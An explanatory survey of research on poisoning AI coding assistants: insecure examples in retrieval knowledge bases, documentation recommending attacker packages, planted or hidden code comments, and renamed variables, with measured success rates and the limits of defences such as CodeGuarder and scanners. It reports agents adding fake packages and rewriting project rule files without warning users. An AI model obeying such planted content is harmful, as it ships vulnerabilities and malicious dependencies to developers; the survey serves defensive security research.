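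## How does a poisoned knowledge base lead to insecure code?

Outside text can reach a model through a knowledge base built from public repositories, forums and datasets. A search program picks out the entries that fit a developer's request, perhaps months after they were added, and puts them in the prompt. The attacker may not need to give the model an instruction, because the model may copy an insecure example from those entries. The developer usually sees only the generated code.

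### From the request to the code

In retrieval-augmented code generation, a retriever compares the developer's request, *q*, with the entries in the knowledge base, *C*, and returns a list *R* of the *K* best matches. A semantic retriever matches texts by meaning, while a keyword retriever scores entries by the words they share with the request. Many systems then use a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the request alongside each candidate and keeps the best *k*. These selected examples, *E*, go into the prompt, and the language model generates the code, *y*. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, write the steps as

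*R* = Retrieve(*q*, *C*, *K*)

*E* = Rerank(*q*, *R*, *k*)

*y* = LLM(*q*, *E*)

An attack has to pass two tests. The poisoned entry, *p*, must be among the selected examples, and the generated code must contain the weakness, *w*, that the attacker wanted. Gadey and colleagues count a success only when both conditions hold:

success = 1 if *p* ∈ *E* and *y* contains *w*; otherwise 0.

The success rate is therefore the share of requests that retrieve the poisoned entry, multiplied by the share of those in which the generated code has the weakness. An entry that has little to do with the request isn't retrieved, and a well-matched entry can still fail if the model fixes the flaw while adapting the code.

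Meeting this condition doesn't show that the entry caused the weakness, so a success rate still needs a baseline from the same requests run with an unpoisoned knowledge base.

### Insecure examples without instructions

In February 2025, Lin, Chen and colleagues published *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, the first study of insecure examples in a knowledge base used for code generation. They filled the knowledge base with 12,053 C, C++, Java and Python functions from real projects. Each had contained a security flaw that its developers fixed, and the attacker's examples came from the earlier, insecure versions. The model received a description of a function and one retrieved example, and another language model judged whether the resulting code was vulnerable.

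In one scenario, the attacker knows or can predict the request, perhaps from a project's public plans, and adds one to nine matching insecure functions to the knowledge base. In the other, the attacker can't predict requests and adds insecure versions of common kinds of function. The next table shows the share of generated code that the judge considered vulnerable.

| Retriever and model | No poison | Request known, 1 example | Request known, 9 examples | Request unknown, 20% added | Request unknown, 100% added |
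|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic, GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 32% | 47% |
| Semantic, Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 37% | 28% | 38% |
| Semantic, Code Llama 13B | 29% | 48% | 53% | 36% | 52% |
| Semantic, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 25% | 44% | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| Keyword, GPT-4o | 27% | 30% | 33% | 29% | 37% |
| Keyword, Llama 3 8B | 22% | 28% | 33% | 26% | 40% |
| Keyword, Code Llama 13B | 27% | 33% | 37% | 35% | 45% |
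| Keyword, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 28% | 33% | 35% | 31% | 43% |

(The percentages added are relative to the size of the clean knowledge base, so 20 per cent means about 2,400 insecure functions.)

According to the paper's abstract, a single poisoned example can compromise up to 48 per cent of the generated code. Code Llama produced vulnerable code 29 per cent of the time without poisoning, so the example added 19 percentage points. The researchers also chose a separate example for each request, so no single entry affected half of everything the model wrote.

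An attacker who can't predict requests has to plant far more insecure functions than one who can. With the semantic retriever, planting one well-chosen function per request made 38 per cent of the retrieved examples vulnerable. Reaching 35 per cent without knowing the requests took 9,642 functions, which a maintainer would be more likely to notice.

The more accurate retriever was also more dangerous, because it was better at finding the poisoned examples. The semantic retriever ranked the right function first for 79 per cent of requests, compared with 14 per cent for the keyword retriever. Across both retrievers, the share of vulnerable code rose from 28 per cent when the poisoned example barely resembled a known request to 53 per cent when the resemblance was close. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several good matches, but they didn't test this, and it would sometimes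 give the developer a worse example.

The set-up favours the attacker, because the insecure code included a flawed version of the function each request described. The judge was also wrong in 16 to 28 per cent of the cases that people checked, depending on the language. If it erred equally often with and without poison, its mistakes would have narrowed the measured gap, so the true increase could be larger than the one in the table.

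### Documentation that recommends an attacker's package

A poisoned entry can also lead a model to import a malicious package. The generated code may look sound, because the harm comes from the package the developer installs to run it. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) poisoned documentation so that it recommended packages an attacker could publish. They counted an attack as successful when the generated code imported the attacker's package, but did not measure whether anyone installed it.

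Their results show that a model can receive many poisoned documents and still rarely follow them. For matplotlib, a popular Python plotting library, an average of 7.4 of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned. GPT-4o-mini imported the attacker's package for 67.7 per cent of the requests, but GPT-4o did so for only 9.7 per cent.

The abstract's claim of success rates above 50 per cent for popular libraries holds only for some models. GPT-4o stayed below 50 per cent for all 12 Python package names the researchers tried. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more vulnerable in Rust, where it imported the attacker's package for 50 to 96 per cent of requests, depending on the package. In JavaScript, no target model exceeded 17 per cent. Some of these rates also come from very few requests. The rates for the plotting library seaborn are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test requests.

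Misspelled package names, common in ordinary software attacks, worked poorly because models tended to correct them. Names that suggested a safer or newer version of a known library worked better. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found a similar pattern when they altered the setup files that production coding agents read. The agents reliably caught blatant misspellings but often accepted plausible variants, and they almost always missed a change in the package's source.

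LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (2026) describes an audit of Context Hub, a documentation service that supplies agents with programming guides contributed by its users. The auditor, Mickey Shmueli, wrote two guides that recommended nonexistent packages and served them from a local copy of the tool, so nothing malicious entered the public collection. Claude Code then built a small payment project in 240 isolated runs. Each request told the agent which guide to fetch. This guaranteed retrieval, so the audit tested only whether the agent would imitate a poisoned guide.

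| Model | Fake package added to the project | Project's rule file changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 |
| Claude Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 |

Haiku never warned the user. Sonnet warned in 38 runs but sometimes added the package anyway. The changes to the rule file may matter more in the long run, because they turn one poisoned guide into a standing instruction that spreads with the project. Even Opus made these changes. However, the agent was instructed to follow the documentation's setup steps, which made compliance more likely. Shmueli also develops a competing tool.

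Developers and agents install packages based on documentation. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers tracked installations of their own package. They received a signal from a Fortune 500 company within an hour and a few dozen more signals later, and traced installations to agents including Claude and Codex. One of the researchers, Alon Hertz, said that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that their human supervisors don't question the documents either.

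### One poisoned entry for each task

Lin and colleagues' attacker had to use whatever insecure functions already existed. In September 2026, Gadey and colleagues tested entries made for particular tasks. Each consisted of insecure code that matched an expected request, together with a false claim that the code was safe. The researchers placed 85 of these entries beside 12,053 clean ones, so the poison made up

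85 / (12,053 + 85) ≈ 0.7 per cent

of the knowledge base. The entries covered ten types of weakness in Java and C, with one entry per expected task.

All 85 entries appeared among the top three results for their requests, after both retrieval and re-ranking. The attack succeeded in 79 of 85 cases (93%) with Code Llama 13B and in 68 of 85 (80%) with each of Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. When the requests were reworded, the entries stayed in the top three and Code Llama still reproduced the weakness in 78 cases.

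The false safety claims contributed little. Without them, the attack still succeeded in 77 cases with Code Llama, so the model was mainly copying the code. Given clean counterparts of the poisoned entries, Code Llama still produced the same weaknesses in 25 cases. The poison therefore raised the rate of these weaknesses from 29 to 93 per cent, a large increase but smaller than the success rate alone implies.

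Perfect retrieval is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers wrote each test request to describe what its poisoned entry did. They also tried 50 requests that nobody had prepared entries for. A poisoned entry reached the top three for eight of these, and the code had the weakness in six of the eight, so

8/50 × 6/8 = 6/50, or 12 per cent.

So the attack depends heavily on guessing what developers will ask for. This can be easy because many developers need the same routine functions, such as file downloads or database queries.

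How often the models reproduced a weakness also depended on its type. All three reproduced command injection, in which a program runs a user's input as a system command, in every test. They reproduced unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, in only half of the tests, often because they substituted a safer method.

The choice of judge affects these numbers. Gadey and colleagues used GLM-5.1 as the judge, but when DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judged the same Qwen outputs, the success rate rose from 0.80 to 1.00. They also compare their average of 0.97 on four weakness types with 0.67 in Lin and colleagues' study. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the gap can't be attributed to the attack alone.

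### Adding security advice to the prompt

CodeGuarder, a defence by some of the researchers who ran the first poisoning study, leaves the poisoned examples in place and adds security advice beside them. In *Give LLMs a Security Course*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a second knowledge base from past vulnerabilities. Each entry describes what the flawed code was for, why it was vulnerable and how developers fixed it.

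CodeGuarder splits each request into smaller tasks and looks up advice for each one. It estimates each task's risk by adding up how often models make the kinds of mistakes the advice covers. It adds the advice for the five riskiest tasks to the prompt, along with the ordinary examples. Splitting the request helps because one function can contain several flaws, such as one in reserving memory and another in copying text into it.

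Four models generated code for CyberSecEval, a benchmark of requests that often lead to insecure code. The table gives the average share of their code that the benchmark's detector classified as secure.

| Knowledge base | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Five insecure examples matched to each request | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Insecure examples added without knowing the requests (10%) | 60.1% | 73.2% |

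The 31.5 per cent gain that the paper reports in the middle row is relative to the starting rate. The absolute gain is 16 percentage points, and a third of the code remained insecure. In the bottom row, poisoning without knowledge of the requests lowered security by less than one point.

CodeGuarder had no tailored entries to contend with in those tests. Gadey and colleagues tried it against their own.

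| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.93 | 0.71 |

In the Code Llama test, 84 of the 85 poisoned entries still reached the prompt, so the outcome depended on whether the model followed the added advice or the poisoned example. The defence was particularly weak against cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that an attacker supplied. Code Llama reproduced this flaw in nine of ten defended cases. In its developers' own tests, CodeGuarder had prevented only about 5 per cent of such flaws, though that figure comes from a handful of cases. The added advice also raised the average generation time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

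CodeGuarder is worth using even when no one is attacking, as the top row of its results indicates. It also did not harm the models' ordinary programming ability, since all four scored the same or slightly better on two standard coding tests.

### Does an insecure example count as prompt injection?

Researchers draw the boundary between prompt injection and knowledge-base poisoning differently. Lin and colleagues discuss them as different attacks, and *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), a study of skills that steer agents towards an attacker's packages, also lists them separately. On a narrow definition, prompt injection makes a model treat data as a command. A plain insecure function contains no command, and a model that adapts it is using a relevant example as the system's designers intended.

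A broader definition of indirect prompt injection includes any planted content that steers a model during a task. An insecure code example fits this definition because the attacker chose it to change the output and, unlike poisoned training data, it acts through the context. This definition is more useful for tracing how an attacker can reach an assistant.

The narrow definition is a better guide to which defences will work. A filter that looks for instructions will miss an insecure function that contains none, and a model that has learned to ignore commands in retrieved text will still copy its code. The 77 successes without any safety claims suggest that the attack hardly needs natural language. Poisoned documentation falls between bare code and explicit instructions because it openly recommends a package. Retrieval can also deliver comments that contain explicit instructions.

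Accidental flaws in a knowledge base can lead to insecure code in much the same way as planted ones. The CodeGuarder paper found that 684 of the 841 Java functions that called random-number routines in CodeSearchNet, a widely used collection of open-source code, used weak randomness. The programmers who wrote them probably meant no harm, and weak randomness is harmless in a game, but it is dangerous if a model copies it into a password generator.

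### How closely the tests resemble deployed assistants

A knowledge base of about 12,000 functions is tiny compared with GitHub or the web, where a poisoned entry would compete with more clean ones and could be pushed out of the top results. Ye, Su and Qian argue that an entry's rank matters more than its share of the collection, and in their tests attacks began to succeed more often when only 0.01 per cent of the documents were poisoned. That was still 3 per cent of the documents about the library in question, a share that would be much harder to reach for a popular library on the open web.

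The results also depend on the search method. When Ye, Su and Qian changed the retriever, GPT-4o-mini's rate of importing a fake version of the data library pandas fell from 36 per cent to between 1 and 30 per cent. They did not simulate a re-ranker. The eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied have no semantic retriever, so the high rates in the semantic tests don't apply to how those agents read local code. Those rates are more relevant to products with semantic search and to outside documentation services.

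Most of the code generators tested are old or small. GPT-4o and Code Llama are well behind current models, and Qwen 3.5 9B, the newest in the CodePoisonRAG tests, is small enough to run on a laptop. Opus's refusal to add the fake packages suggests that stronger models may repair more flaws, and CodeGuarder helped large models more than small ones. But stronger models aren't always safe, since Opus still wrote one of those packages into the project's rules.

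None of these studies measured how often a poisoned entry would get into a real knowledge base. Ye, Su and Qian reported in 2025 that they knew of no real attack of this kind on code generation. They misled Cursor and Copilot in demonstrations but gave no success rates.

### Vetting what goes into the knowledge base

The maintainers of a knowledge base can check an entry once, before thousands of requests use it. Context Hub had no such check when Shmueli audited it in March 2026. Contributors could label their own documents as official, and the software passed the text to agents unfiltered. Maintainers had yet to review three proposed security fixes, though they often accepted documentation changes within hours. Shmueli recommended scanning new documents for unverified packages and requiring contributors to prove that they control the web domain of the product they describe.

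Context7, a similar service, had a related flaw. It let library publishers add custom instructions for AI tools and delivered them to agents unfiltered. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 has more than 8 million downloads. The US government's National Vulnerability Database classes the flaw as prompt injection. According to its entry, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an ordinary request for documentation could lead an agent to leak credentials and delete files. Context7's operator released a fix in February 2026.

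Proof of authorship and filters for instructions would help with cases like these, but they can't detect insecure code from a genuine contributor. Detecting it requires examining the code, and current tools make many mistakes. The judge that Lin and colleagues used missed roughly a quarter of the vulnerable functions when tested on pairs of vulnerable and repaired ones. Its published accuracy figures imply that it would also wrongly flag about one in seven clean functions, or about 1,700 of the 12,053 in their knowledge base. The judge could consult notes on known flaws, so a scan for unfamiliar flaws would probably be less accurate.

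Packages are easier to control, because a company can restrict installation to an approved list. Ye, Su and Qian object that this would push developers even further towards a few dominant libraries. That is a small drawback for a company that already reviews its dependencies, and the list works even when the poisoned document has passed every earlier check.

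## How do comments that never run change the generated code?

A comment can be enough to make a coding assistant write flawed code itself, which a list of approved packages can't prevent. Compilers and interpreters skip comments, but a language model reads them along with the rest of the context. In training it saw many comments followed by code that did what they described, and developers rely on this when they type a comment and let the assistant write the function below it. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) measured how much models rely on comments by removing every comment from a standard set of programming tasks. The models' rate of correct completions fell to about 90 per cent of its usual level.

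A payload in a comment can steer the model but has no effect on how the program runs. Tools that check outside code for malicious behaviour usually analyse what the code would do or run it in a sandbox. *TPIA* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither approach works on a comment. An ordinary supply-chain attacker has to get harmful code past these checks, but with a planted comment, the imported package need not contain any. The flaw first appears in the victim's own project, in code the assistant has just written.

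Anyone who opens a source file can see its comments, unlike the HTML comments that GitHub leaves out of its pages. How suspicious a malicious comment looks depends on its form. A readable instruction can pass for a colleague's note about unfinished work. Other payloads are short strings of words, code fragments and symbols that look meaningless to people but make a model more likely to write a particular kind of flaw.

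### Readable instructions

In October 2026, Munir and colleagues tested readable instructions on ten open-weight models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 700 small, unfinished Python web applications, each containing a comment written like an ordinary to-do note that asked for something insecure. The comments covered ten types of weakness, including SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation. For comparison, each model also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions. Five detectors checked every completion for weaknesses of medium or higher severity.

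| Model | Parameters | Training | Vulnerable, ordinary tasks | Vulnerable, planted instruction | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | Base | 4.7% | 87.7% | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | Instruction-tuned | 3.0% | 85.0% | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | Base | 4.6% | 88.4% | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | Instruction-tuned | 3.6% | 84.7% | 1.96 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 3 billion | Base | 4.4% | 92.3% | 2.15 |
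| Granite 4.0 Micro | 3 billion | Instruction-tuned | 1.7% | 84.1% | 2.06 |
| StarCoderBase | 7 billion | Base | 3.6% | 77.4% | 1.77 |
| StarCoder2 | 3 billion | Instruction-tuned | 5.1% | 88.6% | 1.99 |
| Granite Code | 3 billion | Instruction-tuned | 3.7% | 86.7% | 2.01 |
| CodeLlama | 13 billion | Instruction-tuned | 2.9% | 77.6% | 1.82 |

Between 86 and 91 per cent of each model's vulnerable completions had a weakness that the detectors rated high or critical. One of the five detectors used handwritten patterns that might have matched the requested weaknesses too easily, so Munir and colleagues recalculated the rates without it. The rates fell to about 46 to 54 per cent for StarCoderBase and CodeLlama and 62 to 79 per cent for the other eight models, but were still far above those for ordinary tasks.

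Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, made little difference. The base models averaged 86.5 per cent and the tuned models 84.5 per cent. In the three pairs that shared an original model, the tuned version was less vulnerable by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points. Models therefore seem to tend to act on comments even before instruction tuning. Size didn't explain the differences either, since the largest model had one of the lowest rates and a model with 3 billion parameters had the highest.

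In a smaller test with 30 applications and two models, the researchers moved the comment to the top or bottom of the file. The rates stayed between 70 and 87 per cent, with no statistically significant difference between positions. A reviewer who reads only the lines around the unfinished function could therefore miss a comment that affects it.

The last column of the table gives Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions. It is

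*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and the angles are in radians. For StarCoderBase, the rates are 0.774 and 0.036, so

2 arcsin √0.774 ≈ 2.15

2 arcsin √0.036 ≈ 0.38

*h* ≈ 2.15 − 0.38 = 1.77.

The formula gives more weight to differences near 0 or 100 per cent, where a few points can mean a large relative change. By convention, a value of 0.8 is large. The maximum, for a change from 0 to 100 per cent, is π, or about 3.14. The measure shows how far apart two rates are but not what caused the difference.

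### What the comparison leaves unproved

The cause is uncertain because the ordinary tasks were also less security-sensitive. In every application with an insecure instruction, text from a website visitor reached a sensitive operation, such as a database query. The models might therefore have produced many of the same flaws even if the comment had been neutral.

The earlier study found that, with no attack, roughly 40 per cent of Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios were insecure, which gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If 40 per cent were the right baseline here, the average gap would shrink from about 82 percentage points to 45. This is only an illustration, because that study used a different model and different tasks. But the ratios of 17 to 49 that Munir and colleagues report between the two conditions clearly overstate the effect of the comment alone.

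The trusted prompt also helped the attack by telling the model to complete the parts of the file marked by the planted comment. A developer might well ask an assistant to finish a file's to-do items, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model would obey a comment that the request never mentioned. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not pair a harmless request with a malicious instruction in a separate, untrusted file.

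Some of the instructions were also hard to follow safely. The paper's published example is a request for a feature that lets a website visitor choose which system command to run. Building this feature as described would almost inevitably create a vulnerability, so the result reflects a model's willingness to build unsafe features more than its ability to recognise an attacker.

A better test would use each application twice and change only the instruction. Munir and colleagues say they did not do this because they had no secure counterpart for each application, and because their detectors might flag both versions if the surrounding code already contained the dangerous pattern. The experiment still shows that these small models seldom refused an insecure request in a comment or found a safe way to carry it out.

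### Old code left in a comment

*Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the same files with and without a comment. It studies code that programmers have disabled by turning it into a comment, often to keep it for later. This code contains no instruction, and the experiment involved no attacker. The researchers took 1,000 Python files with a known defect, cut out the defective lines and asked GitHub Copilot and Cursor to fill the gap. They then repeated the request with the defective lines present as a comment, in 11 positions near the gap.

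| Tool and model | Original defect returned, no comment | Original defect returned, defective code in a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 39.4% | 48.3% |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | 50.2% |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 42.6% | 53.3% |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.9% | 71.7% |

(The last column is an average over the 11 positions.)

The comment raised the defect rate by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. The 58 per cent rise cited in the paper's abstract is the largest relative increase for any position, from 416 defective completions to 658. Defective commented-out code led to more defects than harmless commented-out code of the same length, so the comment's content mattered as well as its presence. Of the 1,000 defects, 207 were security vulnerabilities, and most of the others were ordinary bugs or hard-to-maintain code.

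When the researchers deleted the second half of the defective code, the remainder still raised the defect rate, because the models filled in the missing part instead of only copying what was there. Labelling the code as vulnerable made little difference. An explicit instruction to ignore commented-out code reduced the number of defects by at most 22 per cent.

Commented-out code is also common. Huang and colleagues found it in 85 per cent of 6,403 popular Python repositories. CodeQL, the scanner they used, doesn't examine comments, so they had to turn the comments back into working code to check them for defects. A project can reduce this risk without a new security product by deleting commented-out code, since its version history keeps a copy.

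### Strings that look meaningless to people

Attacks with strings that people can't read date from 2024. Yang and colleagues first called theirs TPIA and later renamed it ShadowCode. The payload was a 12-token comment in code that the victim might import or a retrieval system might fetch. The researchers tested 13 malicious goals, each in up to three programming languages, for a total of 31 cases. The goals included weak encryption, a destructive system command and several common types of vulnerability.

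They set a stricter standard for success than Munir and colleagues did. The generated code had to do what the attacker intended, appear in the intended place and follow the programming language's rules. The average success rate was between 82.0 and 86.6 per cent on three open models, and the highest rate for one model and set of tasks was 97.9 per cent. Without an attack, the same models produced the attacker's code 8 to 15 per cent of the time.

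The researchers computed the strings on open models. They then tried them on two commercial products, CodeGeeX and GitHub Copilot.

| Product | Python | C and C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX | 93.3% | 80.4% | 71.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 90.4% | 67.7% | 74.4% |

The abstract reports a success rate above 90 per cent on both products "in all threat cases", but this holds only for Python. The products have changed a great deal since 2024, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, they showed that keeping a model's parameters secret was not enough to protect a product.

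Readable instructions, limited to fewer than 30 tokens, succeeded in only 11 to 26 per cent of attempts on the open models. Munir and colleagues reported much higher rates in 2026, but they counted any weakness of at least medium severity, and their prompt directed the model to the comment. The difference therefore doesn't show that models have become more likely to follow readable comments.

### A comment that is never in the project

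Jenko and colleagues studied an attacker who controls an extension in the developer's editor. Each time the developer requests a completion, the extension adds a short comment to the text before it reaches the model. The comment never appears in the file or on the screen, so a reviewer who reads the entire repository won't find it. Most of the comments were hard for people to interpret, although some contained recognisable code.

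The researchers tested 16 types of weakness in five programming languages, with a separate comment for each type. They gave the models the same tasks with and without the comment, so their results isolate its effect, unlike those of Munir and colleagues. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the comments raised the share of insecure completions from 22 to 73 per cent. Across the completion services and models tested, including GitHub Copilot, the typical rise was about 50 percentage points.

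The attack affected ordinary programming tasks much less. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot solved almost as many standard tasks as before, and no model's accuracy fell by as much as 22 per cent in relative terms. Among three sizes of one model, the larger ones lost less of their accuracy. A developer using a capable assistant would therefore have little reason to suspect a problem.

This attacker needs more access than someone who plants a comment in a package. A malicious extension can already run commands with the developer's privileges, so it could steal files directly. Insecure suggestions may still appeal to an attacker because the developer accepts them and they remain in the product after the extension is gone. Cleaning the repository does not stop this attack. Jenko and colleagues suggest that completion services watch for strings that recur unusually often in a user's requests,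 which is practical because the attack adds the same comment to every request.

### Removing the comment or checking the result

The simplest countermeasure is to delete all comments before the model reads the code, but the resulting 10 per cent loss of correct completions is substantial. Deleting comments also leaves other text that the model can read. When Yang and colleagues moved their strings from comments into the value of a variable or a printed message, the attack's success rate fell by only 6 to 15 percentage points.

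More selective defences also had problems. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability caught over 89 per cent of the requests that Jenko and colleagues had altered. But it also rejected so many normal requests that the rate of correct completions fell to less than a third of its usual level. When they relaxed the filter enough to let every normal request through, it caught no attacks. Restricting comments to standard English characters didn't help, because the attack worked equally well with only those characters. Adding a comment with an instruction to write secure code lowered the share of insecure completions only from 76 to 62 per cent.

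Checking the generated code avoids the need to recognise the payload. Munir and colleagues measured how many of the vulnerable completions each of three automatic screens would catch: Bandit, a widely used Python scanner; taint analysis, which traces whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation; and Phi-3, a small language model prompted to judge the code.

| Screen | Vulnerable completions caught | Missed | Missed, by the stricter comparison |
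|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4% | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Taint analysis | 32.1% | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| Language model | 71.0% | 29.0% | 32.1% |
| All three together | 78.4% | 21.6% | 25.5% |

Each screen was also one of the five detectors that decided which completions were vulnerable, so it was partly tested against its own results. The last column gives a stricter comparison, which leaves the tested screen out of that decision. In both comparisons, the best single screen missed about a third of the insecure code. Since roughly 85 per cent of the completions were vulnerable, about a quarter of all completions would have been insecure and still passed the language model's check.

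No person checked which completions were vulnerable, so these rates measure agreement among detectors. They also cover only vulnerable completions, so they don't show how often a screen would block safe code. A stronger model would probably catch more than Phi-3, which is small and old.

Scanners may do worse in everyday use than in research. Jenko and colleagues found CodeQL 98 per cent accurate in their experiment, but they knew which weakness to look for in each task and could choose the matching rule. A company scanning a new project doesn't know which weakness to look for. The researchers also note that companies rarely configure such tools well and that attackers could target flaws the tools don't cover.

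### Tests on newer models

There is less evidence on recent models, and most of it concerns small ones. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removes or neutralises suspicious parts of outside code before a model reads it. The samples came from six attacks, including ShadowCode and the one by Jenko and colleagues. Without the filter, the attacks succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, 24.1 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 27.1 per cent on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The filter reduced these rates to between 5.8 and 8.3 per cent.

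These rates are much lower than those in the original studies, but they don't show how far models have improved at resisting comments, because the samples also included renamed variables and decoy code. Cheng and colleagues also give no failure rate for the same tasks without an attack. The filter was better at detecting the two comment attacks than the other four on average. Its F1 score, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, was 0.85 for ShadowCode and 0.90 for the attack by Jenko and colleagues.

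Munir and colleagues give one example from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in July 2026. The model refused a direct request for code that would let users set their own administrator rights, but it wrote the same vulnerability when the request appeared as a comment in unfinished code. They present this as an illustration and did not measure how often it happens. The example suggests that a model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to how it behaves when completing code.

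Comments have much less influence when a model reviews code that already exists. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 vulnerable code samples, each with several sets of comments. Some comments falsely claimed that a security team had approved the code or that another system had already checked the input. Misleading comments lowered the detection rate by at most 5 percentage points and raised it by at most 4, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Without comments, the five commercial models found 89 to 96 per cent of the flaws.

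Thornton argues that a reviewing model can check the comment against the code, while during generation the code doesn't exist yet and the comment helps determine what the model writes. This explanation is plausible, but the paper exaggerates the contrast when it cites success rates of 75 to 100 per cent for attacks on code generation, because the upper figure comes from a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers. False safety claims did add little in the poisoned examples of Gadey and colleagues, where the model was generating code but could copy the flaw from working code it was shown.

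The test of reviewers also had limits. It used misleading comments fixed in advance, so an attacker who could try different versions against a particular model might do better. Thornton wrote all the samples and confirmed that ordinary scanners could detect every flaw, which may have made the flaws easier for the models to detect too. SecurityBrief Asia describes a separate test with a similar but less uniform result. Several leading models largely resisted small numbers of deceptive comments, while one cheaper model remained particularly vulnerable.

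For automated review, Thornton found that removing comments made weaker models miss more flaws, because accurate comments had helped them understand the code. Giving the models a scanner's findings worked better and raised detection to 96.9 per cent. Combining a language model with scanners also caught more flaws in generated code than either did alone. Resistance to false comments doesn't extend to rule files, though. In live tests by Isbarov and colleagues, a rule file made Claude overlook a flaw.

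## Can harmless changes to code steer an assistant?

A file with no comments still contains the names that programmers gave to its variables and functions. These names rarely affect how the program runs, but a model uses them as clues to what the code is for. An attacker can therefore try to influence generated code by renaming something in a file without changing how the code works.

### When two programs behave the same

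A semantics-preserving transformation changes how source code looks without changing what it does. For example, these two Python functions add up a list of prices in the same way:

```python
def total_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total

def total_price(prices):
    result = 0
    for item in prices:
        result += item
    return result
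```

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, give an exact definition. Two versions of a repository, *C* and *C*′, are equivalent (*C* ≡ *C*′) if, for every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same error, have the same outside effects, and either both stop or both run forever. A transformation *t* preserves semantics if

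*t*(*C*) ≡ *C*

for every repository *C* and every place where *t* applies. Besides renaming, such transformations include swapping the two branches of a condition and adding code that never runs. Even renaming needs care, because a Python program can look up its own variable names while it runs.

### Why a model can answer differently

Equivalence depends on what programs do when they run, whereas a model's output depends on their text. In the notation used earlier for the trusted region *D* and the untrusted region *U*, a fully robust assistant would satisfy

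π( · | *D* ∪ *t*(*U*) ) = π( · | *D* ∪ *U* ),

apart from using the new names where its code refers to them. Training doesn't guarantee this. It rewards a model for using any clue that helps predict the next piece of code, and names are usually good clues.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, argue that models give these clues too much weight. They replaced informative names with placeholders, or with names from an unrelated program, without changing the code's structure. Performance generally fell, and the models often described what the misleading names suggested instead of what the code did. Changing the prompt and adding training did not remove the effect. Names mattered less when the model could work out the answer from nearby code. Most of the models tested were from 2024 or earlier.

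Newer models vary widely in how much they rely on variable names. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict the output of short Python programs, then replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24 to 75.75 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 99.24 to 98.37 per cent. Language models therefore do not have to rely heavily on names.

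Renaming can also improve some answers while spoiling others. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), models wrote checks for chip designs. Neutral names raised one model's overall accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, yet 19.5 per cent of its previously correct results became wrong. A study that counts only correct answers turning wrong can therefore report many failures even when renaming helps on average.

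### A colleague's harmless edit

In *XOXO* (March 2025), Štorek, Gupta and colleagues turned this sensitivity into an attack called Cross-Origin Context Poisoning. The attacker is a contributor who can commit changes to a shared project. They predict which feature a colleague will build next, perhaps from the issue tracker, and which files the assistant will gather for that work. They then rename something in one of those files. When the colleague asks for the feature, the assistant includes the renamed code in the context, and the model writes a flawed version of the feature.

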